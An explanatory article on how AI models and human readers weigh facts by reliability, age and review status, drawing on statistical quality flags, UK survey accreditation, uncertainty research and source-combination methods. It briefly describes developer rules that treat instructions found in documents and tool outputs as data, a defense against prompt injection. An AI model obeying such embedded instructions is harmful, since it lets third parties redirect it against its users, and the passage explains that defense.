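# How AI systems weigh facts by their reliability, age and review status

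## What it means to weigh a fact by the care behind it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions from text that varies widely in quality. A single answer may draw on a government statistic that was checked for months, a medical guideline that has since been replaced, a retracted paper, or an unsourced comment. Weighing a fact by the care behind it means giving a claim more weight the more carefully people produced and checked it. It also means telling the reader when the answer relies on weak evidence.

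In an invented example, a user asks how much a country's economy grew in the second quarter of last year, and three numbers are available. The national statistics office first estimated 0.6 percent, a month after the quarter ended, then revised this to 0.3 percent after collecting late returns from companies and reviewing the result. A post on a discussion forum gives 2.4 percent without naming a source.

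A careful reader answers 0.3 percent, the reviewed figure. The first estimate of 0.6 percent does not really contradict it, because that was a provisional value, which the office calculated from incomplete data and expected to change. Before the reviewed figure came out, the same reader would have answered 0.6 percent and added that the number was provisional. The reader gives the forum post almost no weight. Growth of 0.6 percent a quarter comes to about 2.4 percent over a year, so the poster may have converted the first estimate to an annual rate without saying so. If so, neither the post nor any copies of it would add independent evidence.

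The right choice also depends on the question. Someone who wants to know why the central bank raised interest rates that August needs the first estimate, since that was the number the bankers had when they decided.

### Reliability, age and review status

A careful reader weighs a fact by its reliability, age and review status. Reliability is how close the method behind the fact usually comes to the truth. Age is the time since someone stated the fact. Review status is whether anyone other than the author has checked the claim, and whether anyone later corrected or withdrew it. All three are metadata, meaning information about the fact that is not part of the fact itself, as are a source's name and a margin of error.

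Reliability, age and review status can each vary while the other two stay fixed. A table may list two unemployment rates published on the same morning after the same review, one for the whole country and one for a district where the survey reached eighty people. Those two figures differ only in reliability. Two census counts of a town, taken ten years apart with the same method and checks, differ only in age. The older count is still correct for its year and misleads only a reader who wants to know the town's current population. Review status can also change on its own. When a journal retracts a paper, the text, date and experiment stay the same, but readers now know that someone examined it and found a fault.

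How much age matters depends on the fact. The melting point of lead in a 1950 handbook is still usable, while the name of a prime minister may be wrong within a week. An outdated document is a genuine document whose statement was once right but no longer holds. Some documents state their own limit, or validity boundary, such as a price list marked as valid until June 30. This boundary is separate from the date of writing. A list from January may lapse in June, and a regulation from twenty years ago may still be in force.

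Recency and review can conflict, because the newest figure is often the one people have had the least time to check. Always taking the most recent number works well for successive revisions of one statistic, but fails when the choice is between an official table and a forum post written a day later.

### Four abilities that are easy to confuse

The question of whether a model "understands" source quality is too vague to test because it covers at least four abilities, and each needs its own test. Suppose a developer gives a model the three growth figures, each with a label.

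| Ability | A test with the growth figures |
|---|---|
| Noticing the property | Ask which of the figures is provisional. |
| Judging it when asked | Ask which figure deserves the most trust, and why. |
| Letting it change the answer | Ask only how much the economy grew. Then swap the labels and ask again. |
| Telling the reader | Supply only the first estimate, and check whether the answer mentions that it is provisional. |

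A model can pass some of these tests and fail others. Noticing takes little more than reading, since the model can copy the word "provisional" from the text. Judging on request is harder, but the request identifies the property to judge. Ordinary users seldom make such requests and instead ask questions such as how much the economy grew.

The test of whether a label changes the answer swaps the labels to check whether the model chose its answer for some other reason. A model that answers 0.3 percent may have picked that number because it came first in the list or because it appeared in the training data. If the answer stays the same after the swap, the labels had no influence on it. Counting correct answers alone does not show whether the labels influenced them, so a high score is weak evidence that the model weighs anything.

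Telling the reader how reliable a figure is is a separate task from choosing which figure to use. A model may choose the reviewed figure without mentioning that there was an alternative, which does little harm in this case but leaves the reader unable to check the choice. It may also include a warning and still use the wrong number. A model that put the same sentence about possible revisions under every statistic would pass a crude test for caveats without helping readers tell reliable figures from unreliable ones. A fair test therefore has to count unnecessary warnings as well as missing ones.

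### Care and prestige

Care here means how people produced and checked a particular fact, and prestige means how well known or respected its source is. The two often go together. A large statistics office, for example, has trained staff, written procedures and a reputation to lose. A source's name is also quick to read, while a record of who checked what may not exist. Most document labels therefore give a publisher, a journal, a web domain or an author's job title. These labels record prestige, and people who rely on them assume that the facts were also produced and checked with care.

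That assumption fails for the growth figures. The reviewed 0.3 percent and the provisional 0.6 percent come from the same office, so a label with only the office's name wouldn't distinguish them. A retracted paper likewise keeps the name of the famous journal that published it. A careful source can also lack prestige. A volunteer who has read the same rain gauge every morning for thirty years, and logged each repair, may have a better record of local rainfall than a national newspaper.

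Some labels record care directly, including margins of error, retraction notices and quality flags (short codes that statistical agencies attach to individual figures).

The distinction between a source's prestige and the care behind a fact affects what an experiment can prove. Suppose a model prefers a claim when it is attributed to a ministry and rejects the same claim when it is attributed to a blogger. Researchers can call this a source preference, meaning a change in the model's choice when only the named sources change. It is evidence that the model responds to prestige, but the experiment doesn't test whether the model would prefer the ministry's final figure to its first estimate.

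### How facts reach a model

A model can answer from training alone. Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters until it predicts text well, and as a by-product, those parameters come to hold many facts. Research papers call this parametric knowledge, or more plainly, stored knowledge. Training does not store each fact with its source and date, so a model may reproduce a number without the footnote that qualified it.

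The other route is the context, the text a model receives along with the question. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave, describes the format (OpenAI, 2025). A conversation is a list of messages, and each message has fields for the sender's role, the recipient, the content, optional settings, and whether the model's turn is over. The role field separates, for example, a developer's message from a user's message or from the output of a tool such as a web browser. No field holds the date of a fact, its margin of error or its review status.

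Metadata of that kind therefore has to go into the content as plain text beside the passage, for example "Source: national statistics office. Status: provisional." The software converts this label into tokens (words or pieces of words), as it does the passage. The format doesn't force the model to use the label, and someone who writes a bad passage can still give it a flattering label.

Many products fill the context automatically through retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The system first splits a collection of documents into short passages. When a question arrives, it searches for the passages that match best, often reorders them with a second model called a re-ranker, and puts the top few into the context. The model then answers from those passages. Information about a fact's quality can be lost at several points. Splitting a document may separate a table's figures from the note below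 that marks them as provisional. A retraction notice is often a separate document, which the search may not find.

Long conversations have a similar weakness. OpenAI explained that when a conversation grows too long for the model, ChatGPT may shorten it, keeping the newest and most relevant parts, and that the user may not know which parts the model can still use. A warning about a figure at the start of the conversation can then be lost while later messages keep repeating the figure.

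Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when the context contradicts a model's stored knowledge or two documents in the context contradict each other. Many experiments on source quality create such conflicts on purpose.

### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic also uses in training, sets out the company's intentions for its AI model, Claude. It uses the term "conversational inputs" for tool results, documents, search results and similar content, whether a user supplies it or Claude fetches it, and asks Claude to use good judgment about all of it. For example, Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should show appropriate skepticism toward "low-quality or unreliable websites". When one instance of Claude directs others, the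 reports it gets back are also conversational inputs, so a growth figure in a subordinate agent's summary should get the same scrutiny as one from a web page.

These examples are about the reliability of whole tools and whole websites. They do not cover a choice between provisional and final figures from the same trustworthy office, and the passage mentions neither age nor review status. This fits the document's general method. Askell and colleagues prefer cultivating judgment to writing strict rules because, they argue, rules often fail to anticipate situations, though they accept that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate. The passage therefore gives testers no specific rule for checking whether Claude handles provisional figures as Anthropic intends.

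The same passage also distinguishes believing a source from obeying it. Claude should treat instructions inside a document or a search result as information, and need not carry them out. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take that into account and act on what the user wants. OpenAI makes this distinction through its chain of command, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a framework for deciding which instructions apply. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI put tool messages and quoted text at the lowest of six levels, "No Authority", and told the model to ignore instructions there unless a higher level delegates authority to them. This is mainly a defense against manipulation. It does not determine how far the model should believe a number in the same document, and a search result with no authority to give instructions may well be the best evidence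 of how much an economy grew.

OpenAI published the current version of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The accompanying announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes the aim as good judgment in situations that instructions do not explicitly address. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old. He found that the chain of command was fundamentally unchanged and that the new version had several added pages on the use of context.

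KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article in a German publication for IT professionals, describes a new section of OpenAI's Model Spec called "Consider context carefully", which covers earlier conversations, saved memories, files and tool results. Under this section, the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available." It should weigh the usefulness of a piece of context against the risk that the context is stale, that the model misreads it, or that it would reach the wrong audience. The model should also keep what the user said separate from what it inferred.

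Most of this, however, concerns evidence about the user. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the section as explaining how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences. A remembered preference can become outdated, as a growth figure can, but nobody publishes a revision and no outside body reviews it.

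OpenAI's requirements are more direct about what a model should tell the reader. Newsroom America reports that honesty and transparency, one of the new version's five values, include being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about. KIberblick adds that the model should answer fully and correctly when asked how it used context, and that it should disclose its assumption or ask when a case is unclear, sensitive or costly. An earlier update, dated August 18 in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This is relevant when a user takes the 2.4 percent figure from the forum and asks why the economy grew by that much.

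Both companies present these texts as goals. Askell and colleagues write that Claude's behavior might not always reflect the constitution, and KIberblick quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". It is also unclear how much guidance the new text gives in difficult cases. Mowshowitz objects that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers. That seems true of one example KIberblick recounts, since few people would disagree that an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user when a payee's bank details change. It is harder to say what a model should do with a provisional figure from a respected office when the user has asked for one number and no commentary.

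## How statistical agencies mark the quality of a figure

Many statistical agencies exchange figures and their quality flags through SDMX (Statistical Data and Metadata eXchange), an international standard whose sponsors include the World Bank and Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Version 2.3 of SDMX's *Code list for Observation Status* (November 5, 2025), a list that dates from 2009, contains 23 codes that an agency can attach to an observation, which is a single value such as one country's unemployment rate in one year. Each code describes the value's quality or explains why it is unusual or missing. Nine of the codes matter most to someone deciding how much to rely on a figure.

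| Code | Name | When an agency uses it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Normal value | No special qualification applies. The agency is usually confident in the value and doesn't expect a dramatic revision. |
| P | Provisional value | The agency used its standard method but is almost certain that it will revise the value. |
| E | Estimated value | The agency that sends the data estimated the value, for example from partial data. |
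| F | Forecast value | The value is a prediction for a future date. |
| G | Experimental value | The definitions or collection methods are still under development, and the agency doesn't guarantee its usual quality. |
| I | Value imputed by a receiving agency | The organization that received the data filled a gap in them. |
| B | Time series break | The content or the method has changed since the previous period. |
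| U | Low reliability | The value exists, but its quality is low. |
| V | Unvalidated value | The value is as the respondent sent it, and nobody has evaluated its quality further. |

Codes E and I both mark estimates. A national statistics office uses E for its own estimates. An international body that collects national figures uses I when it estimates a missing figure itself, so a value marked I does not come from the country's official reporting.

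The boundary between P and E is less clear. In the earlier example of economic growth, the office would mark its first estimate of 0.6 percent as P if it had applied its standard method to the returns received so far. It could also justify E, because SDMX's examples of estimates include values an agency produces before all the data are available.

### A short series with several codes

The following invented series gives the unemployment rate of one country, as a reader might download it in December 2026.

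| Year | Rate | Code | Reason for the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.9% | A | Nothing special to report |
| 2021 | 4.7% | I | No survey took place, and an international body filled the gap |
| 2022 | 5.0% | none | Unknown |
| 2023 | 6.2% | B | The office introduced a new questionnaire |
| 2024 | 6.4% | U | Few households answered |
| 2025 | 6.1% | P | The office expects to revise the rate |
| 2026 | 5.8% | E | The office had data for only nine months |
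| 2027 | 5.5% | F | The rate is a forecast |

The codes cast doubt on both the apparent jump in unemployment in 2023 and its apparent steady fall since 2024. The jump may come entirely from the new questionnaire. The fall starts from an unreliable figure, and the later figures are a provisional value, a partial estimate and a forecast. An AI system should tell a user who asks whether unemployment is falling that the evidence is weak, even though every number in the table comes from a reputable organization.

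### Weaknesses of the code list

SDMX describes its own codes as "known to be heterogeneous" and says it keeps different concepts in one list for practical and historical reasons. Code H marks a value missing because of a holiday or weekend, S a value affected by a strike or other special event, and N a small number that rounds to zero. The same list includes U, which is a direct judgment of quality.

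The codes describe different things, so they don't form a scale from good to bad. F concerns time, I concerns who did the calculation, and B concerns whether the figure can be compared with the previous one. A figure marked B may be the most accurate in its series if the agency changed its method to fix a fault. Software that always chose figures marked A over others would discard it.

More than one code may also fit a single value. SDMX's registry of definitions gives the example of a break in method that coincides with an estimate. If a data format has room for only one code, the agency has to choose which fact to leave out. The choice is harder for totals. Suppose an organization adds up figures from five countries, where three small countries have figures marked P, another small one has B and the largest has U. The total would get P if the organization used the most common code, U if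 it weighted each code by the country's share, and B if it always gave priority to breaks.

SDMX has separate code lists for reliability, the reasons for a break in a time series, and confidentiality. It adopted the reliability list in June 2022, but its observation-status list still contains U, the code for low reliability.

Code E has an especially wide meaning. An agency may use it for a reconstruction of past figures, a calculation from partial data, the results of a pilot study, or data that it considers poor. It overlaps with G for pilot studies and with U for poor data. Two values marked E can therefore differ greatly in reliability. Agencies can explain the difference in a free-text comment, but SDMX suggests this only where needed.

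Missing codes can also make readers slightly too confident in a figure. Some data formats don't require a status code, and in that case SDMX allows readers to assume A, the code for a normal value. The 2022 rate in the invented series would then count as normal. That may be correct, but the blank could equally mean that the office never uses codes, or that a program dropped the code while copying the table.

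Version 2.3 added two codes that let an agency distinguish a value with no known problems from one whose status is unknown. Code _U means that the status of a value is unknown. Code X means that the value came from an external organization and that its status is unavailable, perhaps because that organization doesn't use flags. SDMX asks agencies that use X to describe the source in a comment or another field.

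The improvement depends on people entering the codes. SDMX announced the new codes in *Version 2.3 of CL_OBS_STATUS Released*, which also reminded readers that they can assume A when no code is present. In May 2026, the registry's entry for observation status still pointed to version 2.1 of the list, from 2016, which has neither _U nor X. The notation can also cause mistakes, since a program that strips the underscore from _U changes "unknown" into "low reliability".

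According to Statistics Canada's archived guide *Symbols*, the agency had assessed the quality of any figure without a quality symbol as "acceptable or better". This gave a blank a sounder basis than the SDMX rule does, since under that rule a blank may mean only that nobody recorded an assessment.

### Grades based on sampling error

Other agencies grade figures by calculation. Most surveys question only a sample of people, so a different sample would have given a somewhat different result. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. Dividing it by the estimate gives the coefficient of variation, which some agencies call the relative standard error:

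coefficient of variation = standard error ÷ estimate × 100%

Suppose a survey estimates that 40,000 people in a region are unemployed, with a standard error of 8,000. The coefficient of variation is 20 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from roughly 24,000 to 56,000.

Statistics Canada's archived table *Quality indicators* converts the coefficient into letter grades. Grade A, "excellent", covers values below 5 percent, B those below 10, C those below 15 and D, "acceptable", those below 25. E means "use with caution", and F means that the figure is too unreliable to publish. A guide to another Statistics Canada survey uses different cut-offs and marks marginal estimates with an M. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Technical Note Data Quality* puts one asterisk before figures that should be used with caution and two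 before those too unreliable for general use.

| Scheme | No warning | Caution | Too unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics Canada, letter grades | Up to 24.9% (A to D) | 25.0% to 34.9% (E) | Above 35% (F) |
| Statistics Canada, other survey | Up to 16.5% | 16.6% to 33.3% (M) | Above 33.3% |
| Australian Bureau of Statistics | Up to 25% | Above 25%, up to 50% (*) | Above 50% (**) |

These documents are older, and the agencies' current surveys may use other thresholds. The same estimate can be marked very differently depending on the scheme. The estimate of 40,000 unemployed people would get a D for "acceptable" under the letter grades, a warning in the other Canadian survey, and no mark in Australia. An estimate with a coefficient of variation of 40 percent would be unpublishable under the letter grades but would appear in an Australian table with one asterisk.

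Even a single agency can define the same letters in different ways. Statistics Canada's *Quality indicator interpretation*, another archived table, combines the coefficient of variation with the imputation rate, the share of data that the agency filled in itself. With a coefficient of 20 percent, an estimate gets a D if the imputation rate is below 10 percent, an E if it is between 10 and 33 percent, and an F if it is higher.

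Letters also change meaning between systems. In the SDMX list, F marks a forecast, E an estimate and A a normal value. In the Canadian grades, F means "too unreliable to be published", E means "use with caution" and A means "excellent". A number followed by "F" is therefore ambiguous unless the language model also receives the table's legend.

Eurostat follows SDMX more closely but writes its status flags in lowercase. They include b for a break, e for an estimate, f for a forecast, p for provisional and u for low reliability. Since January 27, 2025, Eurostat has kept confidentiality flags in a separate list, in capitals. Capital P concerns information under non-statistical confidentiality agreements, so software that converts text to lowercase would make it identical to the flag for provisional values.

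The 2025 change also replaced some older flags. Eurostat's own estimates used to be flagged s and now come under i, so old and new downloads may mark the same kind of value differently. Eurostat's list has no counterpart to A, _U or X, so an unflagged figure could be one that Eurostat considers normal or one whose status it doesn't know.

Unlike a status code, a grade based on the coefficient of variation indicates a definite size of sampling error. Its main limitation is that it covers only the variation between samples. If young people rarely answer a survey, sampling more of everyone else reduces the coefficient without correcting the result, so a precise but wrong number could earn an A. The coefficient can also be misleading when the estimate is near zero. If employment rose by 1,000 with a standard error of 10,000, the coefficient is 1,000 percent, although "little or no change" may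 be a useful finding.

### Accreditation and the Labour Force Survey

The United Kingdom also marks the review status of whole sets of statistics. The independent Office for Statistics Regulation checks official statistics against a code of practice with standards for trustworthiness, quality and value. Those that pass may carry a badge that labels them accredited official statistics.

Under the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Suspension and cancellation of accreditation*, the regulator suspends accreditation if it thinks the producer can fix the problem within 12 months, and cancels it if not. After a cancellation, the producer must request a new assessment to regain accreditation. The regulator is most concerned about users who trust poor statistics too much because they see the accreditation badge. However, a producer that discovers a serious fault must wait for the regulator to decide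 whether to remove accreditation. Removal also usually applies only to future releases, so older ones may keep the badge. In February 2026 the regulator suspended the accreditation of Scotland's breast cancer screening statistics over data problems that affected every release from 2015/16 onward.

The best-known recent case is the Labour Force Survey, the main household survey behind the UK's unemployment rate. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *State of the UK Statistical System 2026* (2026) reports that the survey's response rate fell to 12.7 percent in July to September 2023, and that the regulator removed its accreditation that November. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which runs the survey, then took steps including adding interviewers and raising payments to respondents. The response rate reached 21.3 percent in early 2025, and by late that year response levels were close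 to those before the pandemic.

Many other statistics depend on the same answers. The Annual Population Survey, which provides more detailed estimates, reuses responses from the Labour Force Survey. *OSR's statement on the Labour Force Survey derived estimates*, from the Office for Statistics Regulation, listed 14 outputs that had lost accreditation as a result. Across all official statistics, suspensions and cancellations of accreditation rose from 4 in 2023/24 to 16 in 2024/25 and 23 in 2025/26. These surveys accounted for 14 of the cases in 2024/25 but only four in 2025/26. The regulator regards the rise partly as a healthy sign, because it shows that statistics can lose their accreditation.

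On August 11, 2026, ONS directors McKeown and Woolford (2026) told the regulator in *Designation of Labour Force Survey and Annual Population Survey outputs* that the ONS would stop labeling these outputs "official statistics in development" and call them simply "official statistics", because the Labour Force Survey had improved. But they said the ONS would not seek reaccreditation, because it wanted to concentrate on the replacement, the Transformed Labour Force Survey. According to Allwork.Space's *U.K. Delays Labor Market Survey Overhaul To 2027* (2026), the ONS considers November 2027 the most likely date for the switch.

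The regulator's director general, Humpherson, replied in *Ed Humpherson to Liz McKeown and Jennet Woolford*. The reply moved 20 sets of statistics from "suspended" to "cancelled", including figures on adult smoking and on healthy life expectancy in Scotland. Humpherson wrote that he made the decision because the suspension had lasted a long time and the ONS was not trying to end it, not because of concerns about the quality of the statistics.

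One label improved from "in development" to "official statistics", but the accreditation status went from "suspended" to "cancelled", which sounds worse. A person or model that knew only the accreditation status would probably conclude that the survey got worse in 2026, even though its response rate had recovered.

The badge can also appear beside figures that it doesn't cover. It is at the top of ONS's *Labour market overview, UK* (2026), released on October 20. That bulletin combines several sources, as the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Update report Labour Force Survey transformation* explains. Its payroll figures come from tax records, and the regulator confirmed their accreditation in July 2025. Its unemployment rate comes mainly from the Labour Force Survey and has not been accredited since November 2023. McKeown and Woolford promised that each affected output would explain its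 new designation, but a program that copied only the badge and the unemployment rate would get the rate's status wrong.

A survey can still be inaccurate after its response rate recovers. The regulator points out that larger samples make estimates more stable but don't correct for respondents being unlike the rest of the population. It cites research on three Scottish household surveys in which younger people, private renters and people in deprived areas were among the groups less well represented.

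To look for this kind of bias, the ONS linked Labour Force Survey responses to payroll tax records. The method can show whether people in work are more or less likely to answer, and how the employment estimates would change if the ONS adjusted for that difference. In *Building a clearer picture of the labour market*, McKeown and Ayoubkhani (2026) describe the research as early and say more work is needed before the ONS can decide whether to use the method in official statistics. For now the ONS recommends that users also consult administrative data when they assess changes in employment, but this advice is not part of the labels "official statistics" and "cancelled accreditation".

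### The US federal framework

In 2020 the US Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, which brings together statisticians from federal agencies, published *A Framework for Data Quality*. The framework defines quality as the degree to which data capture the information people want, using suitable methods and in a way that sustains public trust. It groups eleven dimensions of quality into three domains.

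| Domain | What it concerns | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Whether the data serve their users | Relevance, accessibility, timeliness, punctuality, granularity |
| Objectivity | Whether the data are accurate and consistent | Accuracy and reliability, coherence |
| Integrity | Whether people can trust how the agency produces and protects the data | Scientific integrity, credibility, computer and physical security, confidentiality |

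Most quality flags belong under objectivity. P, E and U concern accuracy and reliability, while B concerns coherence, which includes whether figures are comparable over time.

Utility is harder to put in a flag because it depends on the reader's question. A national unemployment rate marked A may be excellent but useless to someone who asks about one town, because it lacks granularity, meaning detail by place or group. Dimensions of quality can also conflict. A first estimate of growth is timelier but less accurate than the reviewed figure. Under the framework, agencies should weigh such trade-offs against the purpose of the data, but a flag stays the same for every purpose.

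Scientific integrity, which includes protection from political interference, is hard to judge from flags because agencies assign most of them to their own figures. If a government forced its statistics office to publish a false inflation rate, the office could flag the rate as normal, and readers would see no sign of the pressure. Outside review, such as the British accreditation system, offers some protection.

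The framework also lists credibility separately from accuracy. It defines credibility as the confidence users have in data because of the producer's qualifications and past performance. This is close to prestige, which is distinct from the care taken with a particular figure.

### Whether readers heed the marks

Statistical agencies have long worried that admitting uncertainty about a figure would reduce trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 participants. Participants read factual statements on subjects such as unemployment, immigration and global warming. Some saw only a number, while others also saw a numerical range or a statement in words that the true value could be higher or lower. One experiment repeated an earlier result with a national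 sample, using a preregistered plan, and another took place on the BBC News website.

People who read about the uncertainty perceived the numbers as more uncertain. Their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words rather than as a numerical range. These results are encouraging for agencies that want to publish margins of error, although perceiving uncertainty doesn't show that people would use it in a decision.

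Galvão and Mitchell (2021), in *Communicating Data Uncertainty*, studied a case closer to that of a provisional figure. They ran two waves of a randomized online experiment with members of the British public, using official estimates of the UK's gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy. A control group saw the headline number as the statistics office presented it. Other groups also saw its uncertainty described in words or shown with intervals, shaded strips, bell curves or similar tools.

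Most participants already understood that GDP figures are uncertain. The added information made them less likely to take the estimate at face value, without reducing their trust in the data. The quantitative tools were especially effective, reducing disagreement about how far the figure might be from the truth and bringing people's expectations closer to objective estimates of the uncertainty.

Both studies tested sentences, ranges and pictures, but not whether an ordinary reader notices a small "p" beside a number or knows what it means. The results may therefore not hold for status codes, but they suggest that readers benefit from seeing the size of the uncertainty.

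There is less evidence on the accreditation badge. In September 2026 the CfM-NIESR Survey's *The Quality and Usefulness of ONS Statistics* asked a panel of experts how confident they were in ONS figures as a basis for economic policy. About three-fifths had high confidence in consumer price statistics. Two-fifths had low confidence in labor market statistics, and another tenth had very low confidence. Only 18 people answered, and they probably knew the history of the Labour Force Survey well, so the poll can't show that the loss of the badge influenced them.

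### What a flag leaves out

Code P means that the agency used its standard method and will almost certainly revise the figure. It does not indicate the revision's size, direction or date. The growth estimate of 0.6 percent would carry the same P whether the office later changed it to 0.3 or to 0.7. A reader who wants to adjust for the likely change needs the record of how the agency revised its earlier first estimates.

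Other marks have similar gaps. Code B doesn't show how much of a jump comes from the new method. Code U comes without a margin of error. A letter grade indicates the approximate size of the sampling error, but not whether the figure is too high or too low.

A written note can give the cause, scale and duration of a quality problem, which no SDMX code could convey together. In 2026 the ONS announced that an operational error had left the Labour Force Survey with too few telephone interviewers in May and June. According to the regulator, the survey therefore lost around 1,200 household interviews, or 19 percent, in the later waves of the main sample, and the ONS expected lower quality in July's statistics and a smaller effect afterward. But the number of missing interviews doesn't show whether the resulting unemployment rate is too high or too low.

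## What a quality label can be worth in principle

A quality label is useful when it changes the best answer or a reader's confidence in that answer. If a reader knew how reliable each source was and calculated without mistakes, the rules of probability would determine the size of the change. No real reader knows that much, but experimenters can compare real readers' responses with this calculation. For instance, *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models did not update more for more reliable sources, and the calculation shows how much more they should have updated.

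### Combining two measurements

Suppose one survey puts a country's unemployment rate at 5.0 percent, with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, and another puts it at 5.6 percent, with a standard error of 0.3. An ideal reader averages the two but gives the more precise survey more weight. The right weight shrinks with the square of the standard error. That square is the variance, so statisticians call the method inverse-variance weighting:

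weight = 1 ÷ (standard error)²

The first survey gets a weight of 100 and the second about 11.

combined estimate = (100 × 5.0 + 11.1 × 5.6) ÷ 111.1 ≈ 5.06 percent

The combined estimate has a standard error of about 0.095, slightly lower than that of the first survey alone. A plain average of the two surveys would give 5.3 percent with a standard error of 0.16, which is less precise than using only the first survey.

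The weights don't have to be exact, because most of the benefit comes from knowing that one survey is much weaker than the other. If the second survey were only flagged as having low reliability, and the reader guessed a standard error of 0.2, the combined estimate would be 5.12 percent.

The formula assumes that the surveys' errors are independent and that neither survey is systematically too high or too low. Here the gap of 0.6 points is nearly twice the standard error of the difference, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 6 percent of the time. That is a reason to suspect a problem that the standard errors don't cover, such as a group of people rarely answering one of the surveys.

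### Choosing between claims

Many conflicting claims can't sensibly be averaged. If one source gives a painter's birthplace as Lyon and another gives it as Lille, the reader has to choose between them. A convenient way to compare the sources is by their odds, the chance that a source is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. A source that is right 95 percent of the time has odds of 19 to 1, while one that is right 70 percent of the time has odds of about 2.3 to 1.

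The reader can combine independent sources by multiplying their odds if they agree and dividing if they disagree. If Lyon and Lille are the only possible answers and were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the better source is right are 19 ÷ 2.33, or about 8.1 to 1. The weaker source's answer therefore lowers the reader's confidence from 95 percent to 89 percent but doesn't change which city the reader chooses.

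A reader's stored knowledge sets the odds before the reader consults any source. A reader who already favored Lille by 4 to 1 would end up favoring Lyon by only about 2 to 1. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, use the same rule as their benchmark for language models. A rational model would give its initial leaning a weight of 1. On arithmetic problems they measured weights between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave too little weight to their initial leanings once someone proposed an answer.

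Agreement between independent sources is much stronger evidence when a question has more than two possible answers, as most do. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) multiplies each source's odds of being right by the number of possible wrong answers, assuming all wrong answers are equally likely. The table applies this formula to the case where one 95 percent accurate source disagrees with a growing number of 70 percent accurate sources that all give the same answer.

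| Sources on the other side | Chance that the 95% source is right, one possible wrong answer | The same chance, ten possible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| One | 89% | 85% |
| Two, independent | 78% | 26% |
| Three, independent | 60% | 1.5% |
| Four, independent | 39% | Below 0.1% |
| Four copies of one source | 89% | 85% |

When a question has only two possible answers, reversing the verdict takes four independent sources that are each right 70 percent of the time. If there are ten possible wrong answers, two such sources are enough, because independent sources seldom make the same mistake by chance. Four copies of one source shift the odds no more than that source does alone.

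Some mistakes, however, are far more common than others. Many people may repeat an outdated figure, for example, because they learned it independently while it was still true. Kawada and Kellis's version of the formula allows for this by dividing a source's odds of being right by the share of its errors that give the answer in question. Suppose a source is right 70 percent of the time and 80 percent of its errors repeat one old figure. Its support for that figure multiplies the odds that the figure is correct by about 2.9. If its errors were spread evenly over ten wrong answers, the multiplier would be about 23.

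### Copies and independent sources

The ideal reader knows which sources are independent, but in practice someone has to work it out. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-duplicate text and linked 18.9 percent of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because their sample held only about 28 percent of the collection and so left out many of the matching articles. In a labeled sample of 150 matched pairs, the largest groups were news agency stories (52 pairs) and articles shared between outlets with the same owner (40). False matches, such as identical login pages, made up 27 pairs.

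Computer scientists use the term "truth discovery" for finding the right value when sources conflict. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) explains that the usual methods estimate the answers and the sources' reliability together. They give more credibility to answers that come from well-weighted sources, then more weight to sources whose answers other well-weighted sources support, and repeat both steps until the results settle.

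Weighting sources by reliability can favor a correct answer over a more common wrong one. In the survey's example, the most frequent height for Mount Everest in a set of search results was 29,035 feet, but the correct height was 29,029. However, most methods start by giving every source the same weight, so a large group of copies can determine the initial answer and then look reliable because its members agree.

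Dong and colleagues show how to correct for copied errors, using five invented databases that list the employers of five researchers. Only the first database is entirely correct. The fourth and fifth copy from the third and add a few errors of their own. A simple vote among the databases gets three of the five employers wrong. A program that discounts the suspected copies gets four right, and one that also estimates each database's accuracy gets all five right.

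Shared errors are much stronger evidence of copying than shared right answers. Suppose each database is wrong 20 percent of the time, each question has ten possible wrong answers, and a copier takes 80 percent of its entries from the other database. Under Dong and colleagues' equations, two databases are then about 40 times as likely to share a given wrong answer if one copies the other than if they are independent. They are only 1.2 times as likely to share a right answer, because accurate databases often agree without copying.

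The program can give a suspected copy partial weight instead of discarding it. If there is a 40 percent chance that a second source copies the first, and copiers take 80 percent of their entries, then the second source counts as 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68 of a vote. A third source with the same chance of copying each of the first two counts as 0.68 squared, or 0.46 of a vote. If all three agree, they count as about 2.1 independent sources.

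Li and colleagues point out that this detection fails when sources copy from a good source, because the copies share few errors. Rewording can also hide copying. Metales and colleagues' text-matching program found 92 percent of the reprints they had edited the way newspapers do, but none of the 200 articles they had rewritten with a language model. A label that named the original source of each report would help an ideal reader more than any of these methods, but Metales and colleagues found that some models ignore such a label and treat copies as confirmation.

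Li and colleagues also write that most truth discovery methods assume a source is equally likely to be right about everything. This assumption fails for a statistics office that publishes both provisional and reviewed figures. A single score for the office, like a label that gives only its name, doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of figure. Some methods instead give each source several scores, such as one for each subject.

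### How facts age

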